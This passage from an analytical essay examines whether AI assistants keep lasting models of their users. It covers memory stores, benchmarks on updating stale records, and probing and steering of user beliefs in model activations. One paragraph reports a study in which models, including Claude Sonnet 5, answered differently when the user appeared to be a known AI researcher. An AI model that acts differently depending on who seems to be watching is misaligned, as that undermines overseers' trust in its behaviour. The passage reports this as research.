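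Claude's pause setting is a borderline case because the stored representation survives, but isn't part of anything that guides Claude's behaviour while memory is off. During that time, Anthropic keeps the existing entries, but Claude doesn't use them or write new ones. Claude can't use the line about gluten until the user turns memory back on, after which it can use it for every recipe request.

### A new language model with the same records

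Memory stores can also outlast the language models that read them. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google data works with every model in Gemini's menu. A user can therefore switch models without changing her records. Companies also replace their models over time while keeping users' records. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, sets the memory announcements of 2024 to 2026 beside model releases from Claude 3 to GPT-5.5. Several generations of language model could have read an entry that ChatGPT saved in 2024.

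Suppose the old model took "has a gluten allergy" to mean that the user should avoid bread and pasta, while its replacement also warns her about soy sauce and shared toasters. The record is the same, but the assistant now expects more things to make her ill. If the user model consists of activations, the old model and the new one each built their own, with only the stored line in common. If the store is the user model, it hasn't changed, although it evidently doesn't determine on its own how the assistant will treat her. On the whole-system view, an important part of the user model has changed, though the stored record has not.

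Only written conclusions are sure to survive when the model is replaced. If the old model inferred every week that she cooked for one but never recorded it, the new model has to infer it again and may not. Ordinary text also has an advantage over memories stored in a network's own numerical form, because any capable language model can read a sentence about gluten, while a network with different weights generally could not use the numerical memories.

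Replacing the store is riskier because records can be lost. Anthropic planned for this possibility when it moved users to topic files in 2026. Until 9 September, users could export their legacy memory as text, paste it back into Claude, and point out anything that was missing.

### Importing memories from another company

Google uses this kind of copying to let users switch assistants. In March, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that users could bring memories from other companies' products into Gemini. Under the procedure in Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which writes down what it has about her instead of transferring its memory store directly. She then pastes the answer into Gemini, which creates a new chat from it and saves the details for later conversations.

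Two language models therefore come between the old records and the new ones. If the old assistant fails to retrieve the allergy when it answers the prompt, Gemini never receives it. If the old assistant has wrongly concluded that she is vegetarian, Gemini may receive that conclusion without the chats that led to it. Gaertner describes Google's launch demonstration, in which the pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and describes itself as "a durable synthesis". In Gaertner's view, such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what she said.

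Users can also upload their full chat history as a ZIP file, then search their old conversations and continue them in Gemini. This transfers their own words but not any profile the old assistant had made from them. Someone who does both gives Gemini the old assistant's conclusions and much of the material they were based on.

Neither method moves the user model. The old assistant keeps its records after the import, so there are now two memory stores, and they can diverge. If the user outgrows her allergy and tells only Gemini, the old assistant will keep suggesting gluten-free dinners. Even someone who counts the store as the user model should say that the user has copied part of its content. Gemini has used the old assistant's description of her to start its own record, much as a new doctor starts a file from a referral letter.

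The new record can still be about her. On Recanati's theory, that depends on where the information came from, and it came from her through the old assistant. But she could easily break this link by accidentally pasting in her brother's summary. Gemini would then save his tastes under her account, and the text might not reveal the mistake.

Stored memories persist more fully when the language model is replaced than when they are imported into another assistant. When Google puts a new model behind Gemini, the same records remain in the same account, and Gemini continues to revise them. An import preserves only some of the records' content.

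Judged only on persistence, the memory store is the best candidate for a lasting user model in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Going by their makers' descriptions, it is the only part of these assistants that is specific to one user and can still affect replies months later. The saved facts and profiles are lasting representations of the user, and the saved transcripts are material for making one. Someone who holds the internal-only view can accept all of this and still conclude that these assistants have lasting notes about their users but no lasting user models.

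## Whether stored records change when the person does

A persistent record is useful only while it is accurate. People move, change jobs and lose interest in hobbies, so a store that keeps every line as written becomes less accurate over time. An assistant passes the updating test if what it holds about a user changes appropriately when there is new evidence about her.

### One move and four kinds of revision

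Suppose that the user with the gluten allergy lived in Seattle in March, and that her memory store contained these lines:

- lives in Seattle
- time zone: Pacific
- buys bread at a gluten-free bakery near her apartment
- has a gluten allergy

On 13 June 2026, the user moves from Seattle to Austin, Texas. She never tells the assistant about the move, but two days later she asks for help setting up utilities in her new Austin apartment. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) uses a similar remark to show how new evidence can invalidate an old record without explicitly contradicting it.

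The software could add a line about the Austin apartment and leave the others alone, overwrite "Seattle" with "Austin", or keep the Seattle line but mark it as out of date. It could also revise other records that depended on the old address. The move doesn't change her allergy, but it does change her time zone to Central, which anyone can work out from the city. Her usual bakery is now too far away to recommend, and she hasn't mentioned a new one, so the assistant should treat her usual bakery as unknown.

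The assistant should still be able to find out that she once lived in Seattle. If she asks in October for help listing her previous addresses on a rental application, a store that contains only Austin will be missing the address she needs.

*PACMI* (2026) describes a system with a separate label for each of these outcomes. In its example, an assistant learns that a hotel is sold out on 10 January. The system marks the earlier record about the hotel as superseded. It marks a conclusion that the record supported as needing verification, and a decision based on this information as historical only. A similar record that the news doesn't affect stays active.

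The software must also determine whether anything has changed. If the user had only asked about restaurants in Austin, she might have been planning a weekend there. *MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory controller that can treat new evidence as confirming an old record, replacing it, applying in a different context, or starting a new topic. Its rules prevent one conflicting remark from replacing a well-established record too soon.

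### A list, a table and a profile

How much a store records about the move depends on its design. The table shows what stores with three simple designs would contain after the question about utilities.

| | Append-only list | Latest-value table | Periodically rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Seattle and Austin | Austin | Austin, after the next rewrite |
| Time zone | Pacific | Pacific, unless a rule links it to the address | Central, if the rewriting software infers it |
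| Bakery | Still listed | Still listed | Gone or marked as past, if the software connects it with the move |
| Having lived in Seattle | Kept, but not marked as past | Lost | Kept, if the rewrite retains it |

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that an append-only store provides no way to choose between two values for the same fact, because both have equal status. A search for similar wording may return the older one. Overwriting avoids this but destroys the evidence for the earlier value. They find this fault in Mem0, a tool that extracts short facts from conversations. Another system, Zep, stores facts as dated links and keeps a link after marking it invalid. But it invalidates links one at a time, so invalidating the link to Seattle would not correct the time zone.

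If every line in the append-only list had a date, the language model could infer that Austin came after Seattle and answer correctly, but it would have to repeat that inference for every reply. A dated list therefore fits the view that the store holds only evidence. A rewritten profile already contains the conclusion that she has moved.

### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT

OpenAI has compared ChatGPT's 2024 list of saved memories, the 2025 combination of that list with background synthesis, and the 2026 design based on synthesis. The scores below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026), except the 2024 score for accuracy over time. That score is less certain because it comes only from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026), which has no named author.

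| Ability tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Accuracy over time is the closest of these to the updating test. OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT responded correctly to prompts whose right answer changes over time. In its example, a user visiting Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation and later, back home in California, asks for takeaway that is still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT suggests places open in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning, instead of the restaurants near the user's home that it suggests with the new design. OpenAI says the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

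The rise from 52.2% to 75.1% is large, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own product. The test also scores replies rather than records, so a correct reply could mean either that the software had revised the record or that the language model had used the date on an old record to account for the change. Trips are also easier to handle than many other changes, because the current date is often enough to work out that a trip is over. ChatGPT couldn't have worked out from any date in the store that the user was about to leave Seattle, so the score doesn't show how well it would handle her move.

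### A written profile against vector retrieval

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test from outside OpenAI, directly compares two kinds of store. The researchers created 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media events, such as likes and skipped posts, covering 30 days. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to add personalities, chats, messages and calendars.

In one condition, GPT-5.5 read each user's history in chunks and kept a written profile of up to 4,096 tokens by adding, editing, removing and merging entries. In another, Mem0 stored short dated facts, and vector retrieval selected those closest in meaning to each question. GPT-5.5 wrote the answers in both conditions. In a third condition, it read the full history.

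| Result for GPT-5.5 | Written profile | Vector retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about changed preferences | 79.7% | 56.9% | 73.1% |
| Score on local recommendations after an unannounced move | 46.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The questions about changed preferences tested whether the assistant stopped relying on a short-term interest after it had expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in 51.4% of cases with vector retrieval, compared with 25.7% with the written profile. Typical mistakes across the systems included building an answer around a cruise or car shipment that was no longer relevant. Vector retrieval is prone to this because an old cruise plan is as close in meaning to a question about holidays as a current plan is.

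The profile was better at discarding expired interests, but it showed no such advantage when a user moved to another city without saying so. Every score on that task is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests about 30 questions, so the gap between the profile and vector retrieval may be only two answers. The best score, 70%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 searching the original records with file tools.

Rewriting can also remove facts that are still true, such as that the user lived in Seattle until June. Jiang and colleagues found that each update dropped or rephrased about 14.4% of the profile's lines. By the end, 83.1% of the facts survived in some wording. This share fell to 63.2% when they halved the profile's maximum length and rose to 90.8% when they doubled it.

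### Unannounced changes and dependent facts

A system can score well on an older benchmark without changing anything in its store. LongMemEval, which tests the long-term memory of chat assistants, includes questions about facts that users have updated. Its marking instructions, reproduced in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), accept an answer that includes old information as long as it also gives the required new answer. That is reasonable, since a user may want to hear both, but an append-only list can pass if the language model picks out the newer entry when answering.

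*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that users never state outright. Its 400 scenarios include one in which a user from Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. The best language model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the conversation history directly and scored 55.2% overall. It correctly judged whether an old fact still held 92% of the time when the new evidence concerned the same attribute, such as the user's city, but only 69% of the time when it had to infer the change from another attribute, as when a broken leg ends cycling to work. The overall score is lower mainly because the benchmark also tests whether a model acts on the change, which is a separate problem from revising the record.

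Chao and colleagues also examined what happened inside LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old record among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old records for an update. The old and new records then both remained in the store.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, uses a language model to decide whether to keep each affected record, mark it stale, replace it or treat the current value as unknown. It decides when the evidence arrives, before anyone asks a question. CUPMem scored 68.0% using GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% when it read the history without CUPMem. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to address these failures, so it may do less well on other tests, but the gain suggests that deciding a record's status early helps a lot.

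Revising dependent facts is harder still. In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 100 simulated histories in which users explained how one fact depended on another. For example, a user might say that she would switch to a particular medicine if her diagnosis changed. The systems averaged 3% when they had to work out the new value from such a rule, and 1% when the user had given no replacement and the right answer was that the old value was now uncertain, as with the bakery in Seattle. The names in the histories were fictitious and the users stated every dependency, so these scores are weak evidence about inferences from general knowledge, such as the time zone in Austin.

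The best setup in a smaller trial reached 32% and 59% on these two tasks, at about 70 times the basic cost. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to maintain a single text file. Opus recorded which facts depended on which, and when one changed, it looked for the entries that depended on it and updated them. But it scored only 20% on listing a fact's earlier values in order, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper language model, using the same kind of file. An assistant with these results might correct the user's time zone but be unable to say where she lived before Austin.

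In November 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separated two ways in which an update can fail. The software may not detect that a record needs revision, or it may detect this and write the wrong replacement. They express accuracy on the changed records as

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

where $m$ is the share of changed records that the software fails to flag, $r$ is the share of flagged records that it then gets right, and $a$ is the share of unflagged records that are right anyway, perhaps because newer evidence has produced another entry. Suppose that events in a user's life make ten records wrong. If the software flags eight, corrects six of those and leaves the other two records wrong, then $m = 0.2$, $r = 0.75$, $a = 0$, and accuracy is 60%.

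The simulated users had a year of emails, calendar entries and other records. From these, a memory system derived 48 items for each user, including home city, time zone and a list of important contacts. The user defined an important contact by a rule, such as a minimum number of meetings within a certain period. When the user changed definitions like this one, a memory system that never detected the change got about 7.5% of the affected items right. Another system detected nearly every change and had a language model derive the items again, but it got only about 6.7% right because the model usually derived them incorrectly.

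The four open-weight language models tested got at most 25% of the changed rule-based items right, while fixed code that applied the rules exactly got at least 91%. Programs written by the language models closed most of that gap, and a Claude model that could see all the relevant records scored nearly as high as the fixed code. These results concern items that require counting and filtering. Handling a change of city usually requires less calculation, but the software has to recognise that a question about utilities is evidence of a move.

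### What does the updating

A stored record such as "Lives in Seattle" stays the same after the person moves away unless something updates it. In PersonaMem-v3 and CUPMem, language models rewrote the records. Dutta and colleagues built a controller that determines how to revise its records without calling a language model.

This suggests that the system does the updating, not the store. When Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Opus 4.7, performance with the same kind of text file rose from 0% to 32% on working out new values, and from 7% to 59% on recognising uncertainty. The extra ability did not come from the file. A supporter of the internal-only view could add that the language model's activations are where the system judges that the user has moved, and that the store only receives the result, as a diary does when a secretary corrects an appointment.

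A defender of the store can reply that no memory trace updates itself either. When someone is told that a friend has moved, what she remembers changes because of hearing, language comprehension and other processes outside the physical trace of the old address. Yet nobody concludes that the trace was never part of her memory of the friend. Requiring a representation to revise itself would also exclude the alternatives to the store, weights and activations, because a training program changes the weights and the network computes new activations when it receives a new context.

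The reply succeeds against the claim that a user model must contain whatever revises it. Neither the updating test nor Wahlster and Kobsa's definition requires this.

The form of the store also affects how well updating works. Opus 4.7 scored at most 4% on either dependency task with Mem0 or with Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a graph. Jung and colleagues explain that when both systems break conversations into pieces, they remove the wording that connects one fact to another. Successful updating therefore needed both a capable language model and a store that preserved the dependencies, which supports attributing this ability to the whole system.

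Stored records still differ from memory traces in a living brain, which normally stay connected to the processes that revise them. A user can copy her records and take them elsewhere. Suppose she exports her profile to her laptop on 1 June. By October the assistant has changed her city from Seattle to Austin in the original, but the copy still lists Seattle. The two were identical on 1 June, so no one could have told from the text alone which would be kept up to date.

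Orogat and Mansour reach a similar conclusion about databases. They argue that correctness is a property of the sequence of states a memory passes through, and cannot be judged from individual records. They therefore define a memory's state to include its contents, their organisation, and the policies for changing it. If "the store" means only the saved text, it can pass the updating test only while something else revises it. If the term also covers the policies and the software that carries them out, the store can pass on its own, but it then includes much of what others would call the assistant.

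## What a language model infers about a user in its activations

Someone who holds the internal-only view would look for the user model in the network's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each layer computes 4,096 activations for every token. Since 2024, researchers have searched these activations for traits such as a user's age and gender, and have altered the activations to see whether the replies change.

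### How a probe works

To build a probe for age, a researcher collects conversations labelled with each user's age group, runs them through the language model, and saves the activations from one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe, the simplest kind, then learns one list of weights for each age group. It gives each group $a$ a score:

$$s_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w_a$ is the probe's list of weights for that group, and $b_a$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results, and predicts the group with the highest score. Training changes the probe but not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used in training.

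If the probe does well, the activations differ systematically between, say, children and retired people. The language model might still not use that difference when it replies. Researchers test whether it does with a second experiment, called steering. The weights $w_a$ also define a direction, so a researcher can add a multiple of them to the activations while the network processes the same words, and see whether the reply becomes more suitable for a retired person.

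Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read and steer how Llama-2-Chat-13B represents the user. They trained the probes on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. One set of probes read the activations after a prompt that asked about the user, and was right for 94% to 98% of conversations, depending on the attribute. A second set, meant for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's message and was right for 91% to 96%. Steering with the second set changed the replies as intended in at least 93% of cases.

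Chen and colleagues concluded that the language model had a "user model", and built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings beside the chat. When 19 people tried it, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns, and were right less often for women than for men.

### A definition based on revealed belief

These probes were trained on labels of each user's supposed age or gender. But a language model can be wrong about a user, and its replies will then reflect the mistake. If it mistakes a man for a woman and recommends a dress for a wedding, a probe that reads "male" from the activations is correct about the user but doesn't explain the recommendation.

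For this reason, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) defines a user model by the language model's revealed beliefs, which are the assumptions about the user that can be inferred from its answers. For example, a user might mention the Eiffel Tower and later ask for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the language model gives the rate for the euro, it has probably assumed the user is French.

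To measure a revealed belief, the researchers add follow-up questions to a conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which nationality each answer assumes, and they average its judgements. They then look for a function $\hat{A}$ that takes the activations $h(x)$ for a conversation $x$ and returns a value such as "Japanese". It has to meet two conditions:

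$$\text{Consistency:} \quad \hat{A}(h(x)) = A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$$

$$\text{Control:} \quad \text{if } \hat{A}(h') = a', \text{ then } A_{\text{revealed}}(x;\, h \to h') = a'$$

Consistency requires the function's output to match the belief that the answers reveal. Control requires the answers to change to fit $a'$ when researchers replace the activations $h$ with altered activations $h'$, for which the function returns $a'$. In practice, both are matters of degree, and the study reports how often or how strongly each holds.

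The definition is close to the account that Kass and Finin adapted from Brian Smith, which requires that a model's parts be readable as statements about a person and also help cause behaviour. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these two conditions don't identify one true representation, and that there may not be one. Several functions could meet the conditions for the same network. By this definition, a researcher can show that a network has a user model without being able to say exactly which activations make it up.

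### Reading beliefs with a decoder

A linear probe predicts only the attribute it was trained on. Choi and colleagues instead trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that takes in the original's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The questions can be about the nationality the language model has inferred for the user, or about an attribute that never appeared in the decoder's training.

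Its training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 kinds of user attribute. Each example pairs an instruction that reveals something about the user with a question that depends on it. In one example, the language model is told that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the language model's answer revealed the intended belief about the user, which left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder received only the activations for the user's question, so it could not take its answer directly from the instruction.

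The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with survey data on the participants. To find out which gender Llama-3.1-8B inferred, Choi and colleagues asked it for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and for an obituary, and kept the conversations where both indicated the same gender. The decoder matched the gender in the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the language model directly. It matched the gender in the summary and obituary 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on the true genders.

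Neither 61% nor 56% is far above a coin toss, so the language model often had little idea of the user's gender or was wrong about it. The 73% is more informative because it shows that the decoder partly tracked what the language model assumed, including its mistakes. With the 70B model, the decoder matched the survey 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Direct questions did much worse, at 26% or 6% depending on their form.

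Some revealed beliefs may come from the question rather than the conversation. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models for a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. They found suitably neutral questions only for gender in the 8B model, so that was the only revealed belief they could measure on PRISM. When a conversation says little about the user, the model may have no settled belief about them until someone asks.

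### Changing the beliefs

Choi and colleagues tested whether changing what a decoder read from the activations would also change the language model's answers. They used descriptions in which invented users reveal a trait without naming it, and adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. With a decoder connected to every layer, the language model's answers usually changed to the new value too. A decoder connected to only the middle layer was about as good at reading beliefs, but steering with it changed its own reading and usually not the language model's answers. A method can therefore read an attribute accurately from activations without locating what guides the replies.

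Choi and colleagues also altered individual neurons, using a method that traces which ones contribute to an answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and shows that steering small sets of neurons can change a language model's output. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons linked to France, 26 to India and 8 to South Korea. In one test description, a user can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. When the researchers turned up the France neurons for descriptions like this, the language model became more likely to name France as the user's country. The decoder's reading shifted in much the same way, although the decoder had never been trained on such changes.

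Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a single representation for both reading and steering. Their method uses two frozen copies of the same language model. The teacher reads a conversation, while the student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. A read map $A$ compresses the teacher's activations $h_T$ at one layer into 128 numbers, and a write map $B$ adds those numbers to the student's activations $h_S$ at the same layer:

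$$v = A\,h_T \qquad\qquad \tilde{h}_S = h_S + B\,v$$

Suppose that the language model, after reading a conversation, gives a 70% probability to low income, 25% to middle and 5% to high. The student hasn't seen the conversation, so it can reproduce those probabilities only if the 128 numbers in $v$ carry the necessary information. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{b}_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

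where $b_a(c)$ is the language model's answer about attribute $a$ after reading conversation $c$, and $\hat{b}_a(c)$ is the student's answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The training needs no information about who the users really were. It used about 50,000 texts, some from real chats and some from a collection of adversarial prompts, and 13 attributes that included gender, continent, emotional state and trust in AI.

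To change the inferred gender from male to female, Holmov and colleagues took the difference between the average $v$ for each gender and added it to the activations through $B$. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between the average raw activations, and with random vectors of the same size.

| Share of answers that changed | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
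|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

How well steering works in Llama depends on where researchers write the belief. When they kept the same $v$ but used a random write map, steering worked less well for 85 of 86 pairs of values. The edits were not very precise, since in Llama an edit aimed at one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because someone with a high income is more likely to have gone to university, but they suggest that the network doesn't keep each trait in a separate place.

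The percentages also come from multiple-choice questions of the kind used in training. For open-ended replies, Holmov and colleagues give no rates, only examples, such as an edit that changed which film the language model recommended. Those examples are closer to what a user model is supposed to do, so a measured rate for open-ended replies would be stronger evidence.

### What the user's words already give away

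Holmov and colleagues also found a weakness in probes trained to detect a user's attributes from artificial conversations, which they made by placing a statement such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on similar examples by F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. They scored 0.43 when tested on the language model's beliefs about users in natural conversations, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on artificial ones. The probes trained on artificial conversations had apparently learned to recognise the inserted statements more than any general representation of the user.

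In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether a similar problem affects Chen and colleagues' probes. Garg trained a classifier on how often words, pairs of words and short runs of letters occurred in the text of their conversations, without using any language model's activations.

| Attribute | Classifier using text alone | Chen and colleagues' reading probes | Their steering probes |
|---|---|---|---|
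| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The classifier did almost exactly as well as the reading probes, and better than the steering probes on every attribute. It still scored 91% to 98% when given only the user's side of each conversation, probably because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote these conversations to make each attribute apparent. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style as well as clues about the attribute.

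Garg concludes that the published scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. This objection doesn't apply to all probes. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, reached 97% accuracy. A classifier using only the text scored 49%, about the same as guessing, so the probes found something that the wording didn't give away.

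Apart from what the weights supply, activations can't contain more information about a user than the text that produced them. If the text reveals the user's age, almost any faithful encoding of the text will too, whether or not the network has inferred that age and uses it.

Causal tests help because they hold the text fixed. If researchers change only the activations and the model's replies change, the cause must be in the activations, whereas changing Garg's classifier can't affect a language model's replies. Chen and colleagues' steering experiments provided this causal evidence, and Garg's criticism doesn't apply to it. The probes they used for steering were the less accurate set, yet adding those probes' directions to the activations changed the replies, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction affects behaviour.

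This only partly answers Garg. A strong enough push towards "older adult" might produce advice about retirement even if the network never uses that direction in ordinary conversations with older adults. The random vectors used by Holmov and colleagues rule out the explanation that any disturbance would have the same effect, but they don't rule out this possibility. The best evidence comes from meeting both conditions in Transluce's definition, which require the same function to read beliefs from unaltered conversations and to change those beliefs. Choi and colleagues met both conditions reasonably well on their artificial descriptions. On the real conversations in PRISM, they tested only reading, and they compared the decoder with probes and direct questions but not with a text-only classifier.

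These experiments used open models that are small by current standards. Anthropic researchers have found signs of similar inferences in Claude. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions included users' gender or occupation when the context contained clues to them.

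Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. Descriptions of the language model's activations suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions can contain false details about the context, so a description that mentions a user's occupation isn't enough to show that the language model inferred it. The evidence that it inferred a non-native speaker is more convincing, because the replies and the training data both fitted the descriptions.

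### How activations do on the five tests

Activations pass the test of guiding behaviour. The steering experiments show that some of the information they carry about the user affects how the language model treats that person, such as which film it recommends. Activations also support predictions that could be wrong. For example, the user who eats kimchi jjigae every morning never mentions a country, so a model might predict that they are Korean when they are a Canadian who likes Korean food.

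A model's inferences about the user change quickly within a conversation. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a small study of Llama-3.2-3B, used conversations in which one person takes over from another. In one, a child asks about dinosaurs and then says his mother is taking over the computer. When the switch was announced, a probe's reading of the user's age group changed almost at once. Otherwise the reading took up to two turns on average to change. But the probe was trained on Chen and colleagues' conversations, so it may have responded only to the new speaker's vocabulary.

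Even if the reading reflects what the language model assumed, the network computed new activations for the mother's messages rather than revising an earlier description of the user. The activations for the child's messages stay unchanged. In this respect, the activations are like an append-only list whose later entries depend on the earlier ones.

Activations fail the persistence test in the usual design because the network doesn't keep them between conversations. If the same stored profile is in the context, the network can compute much the same state in every conversation, but it has to recompute it each time.

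A developer could save part of that state. *UPSHIFT (2026)* describes a system that estimates a direction $v_u$ for each user $u$ from how that user has intervened in past interactions. For each new request, the system adds $\alpha v_u$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and leaves the weights unchanged. The user's preferences therefore last between conversations because a memory store outside the network keeps $v_u$. This store contains numbers to add to the activations rather than text for the network to read.

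Holmov and colleagues suggest that their 128 numbers might also serve as a lasting memory, but they haven't tested this. Such a memory might remain partly usable if the language model were replaced. After they fitted a rotation between two models' representations of users, the second model adopted the first model's belief in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

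The inferred representation also does a poor job of distinguishing one user from another. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes allow about 2.8 million combinations, but none of the attributes records an allergy, and two vegetarian nurses in Leeds could easily share all 13 values. Only about 20% of the vectors' content was specific to the user. The rest was, in Rich's terms, a canonical model, describing a default user whom the probes read as male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned.

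This may be partly because the methods find only the attributes that researchers look for. If the gluten allergy is in the context, the activations for the June request probably encode it, though none of these studies tested for anything so specific.

Language models also seem to respond to particular people, not only to types of people. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users, some famous and some invented. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. The shifts were smaller on average for invented people with the same employers as the famous AI researchers. Of 24 language models compared, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell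 than with ordinary users.

Zhong and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, but their results suggest that a network can represent one person as an individual when its training data included enough about her. The weights then hold lasting information about that user, and the context only has to identify her. The weights hold no such information about most users, including the woman with the gluten allergy.

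## What stored records do once the language model reads them

The line about gluten can affect the June recipes only if the search retrieves it, it enters the context, and it influences the language model's activations. The search may miss the line, or the model may ignore it, apply it to an unrelated question, or give more weight to something in the current conversation.

### Recalling an allergy and acting on it

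*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gave 16 systems two tests for each of 1,000 preferences of invented users. A direct question, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies, tested recall of the preference. A request that didn't mention the preference, such as planning a spring picnic, tested whether the system acted on it. A system passed the second test if GPT-5 judged that the system's reply took more account of the preference than the same language model's reply without memory. A system that passes only the first test can recall a preference but doesn't act on it, like the database that could show Mr Jones the amount of his bonus.

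The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the whole history, but on 54.6% when it instead received the short facts Mem0 had extracted from that history. On average, the memory systems acted on preferences about health at the lowest rate.

Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They gave GPT-4o-mini the original conversation and, if that didn't help, a plain statement of the preference. The conversation was enough in 30.7% of cases, which they count as retrieval failures. Only the plain statement worked in 53.0%, which they count as comprehension failures. In the other 16.2%, the model didn't follow even the plain statement. The comprehension share may be too high. Mem0 had already recalled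 the preference in every case, so some of those failures may have occurred because it didn't retrieve its own stored fact for the picnic request.

### Records that intrude and records that lose out

Retrieving more records can also make replies worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 200 cases of "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects a reply about another. The median model failed in 53% of cases, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 4% and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B highest at 91%. These rates don't show how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search procedure to find memories and questions that would cause failures, and counted a case as failed if any of three replies showed the problem.

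Stricter retrieval reduced leakage but also kept out useful records. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for adding a memory to the context from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to zero. But the share of cases in which models failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A dinner request may share few words with a record of a gluten allergy, so a filter this strict could easily exclude that record.

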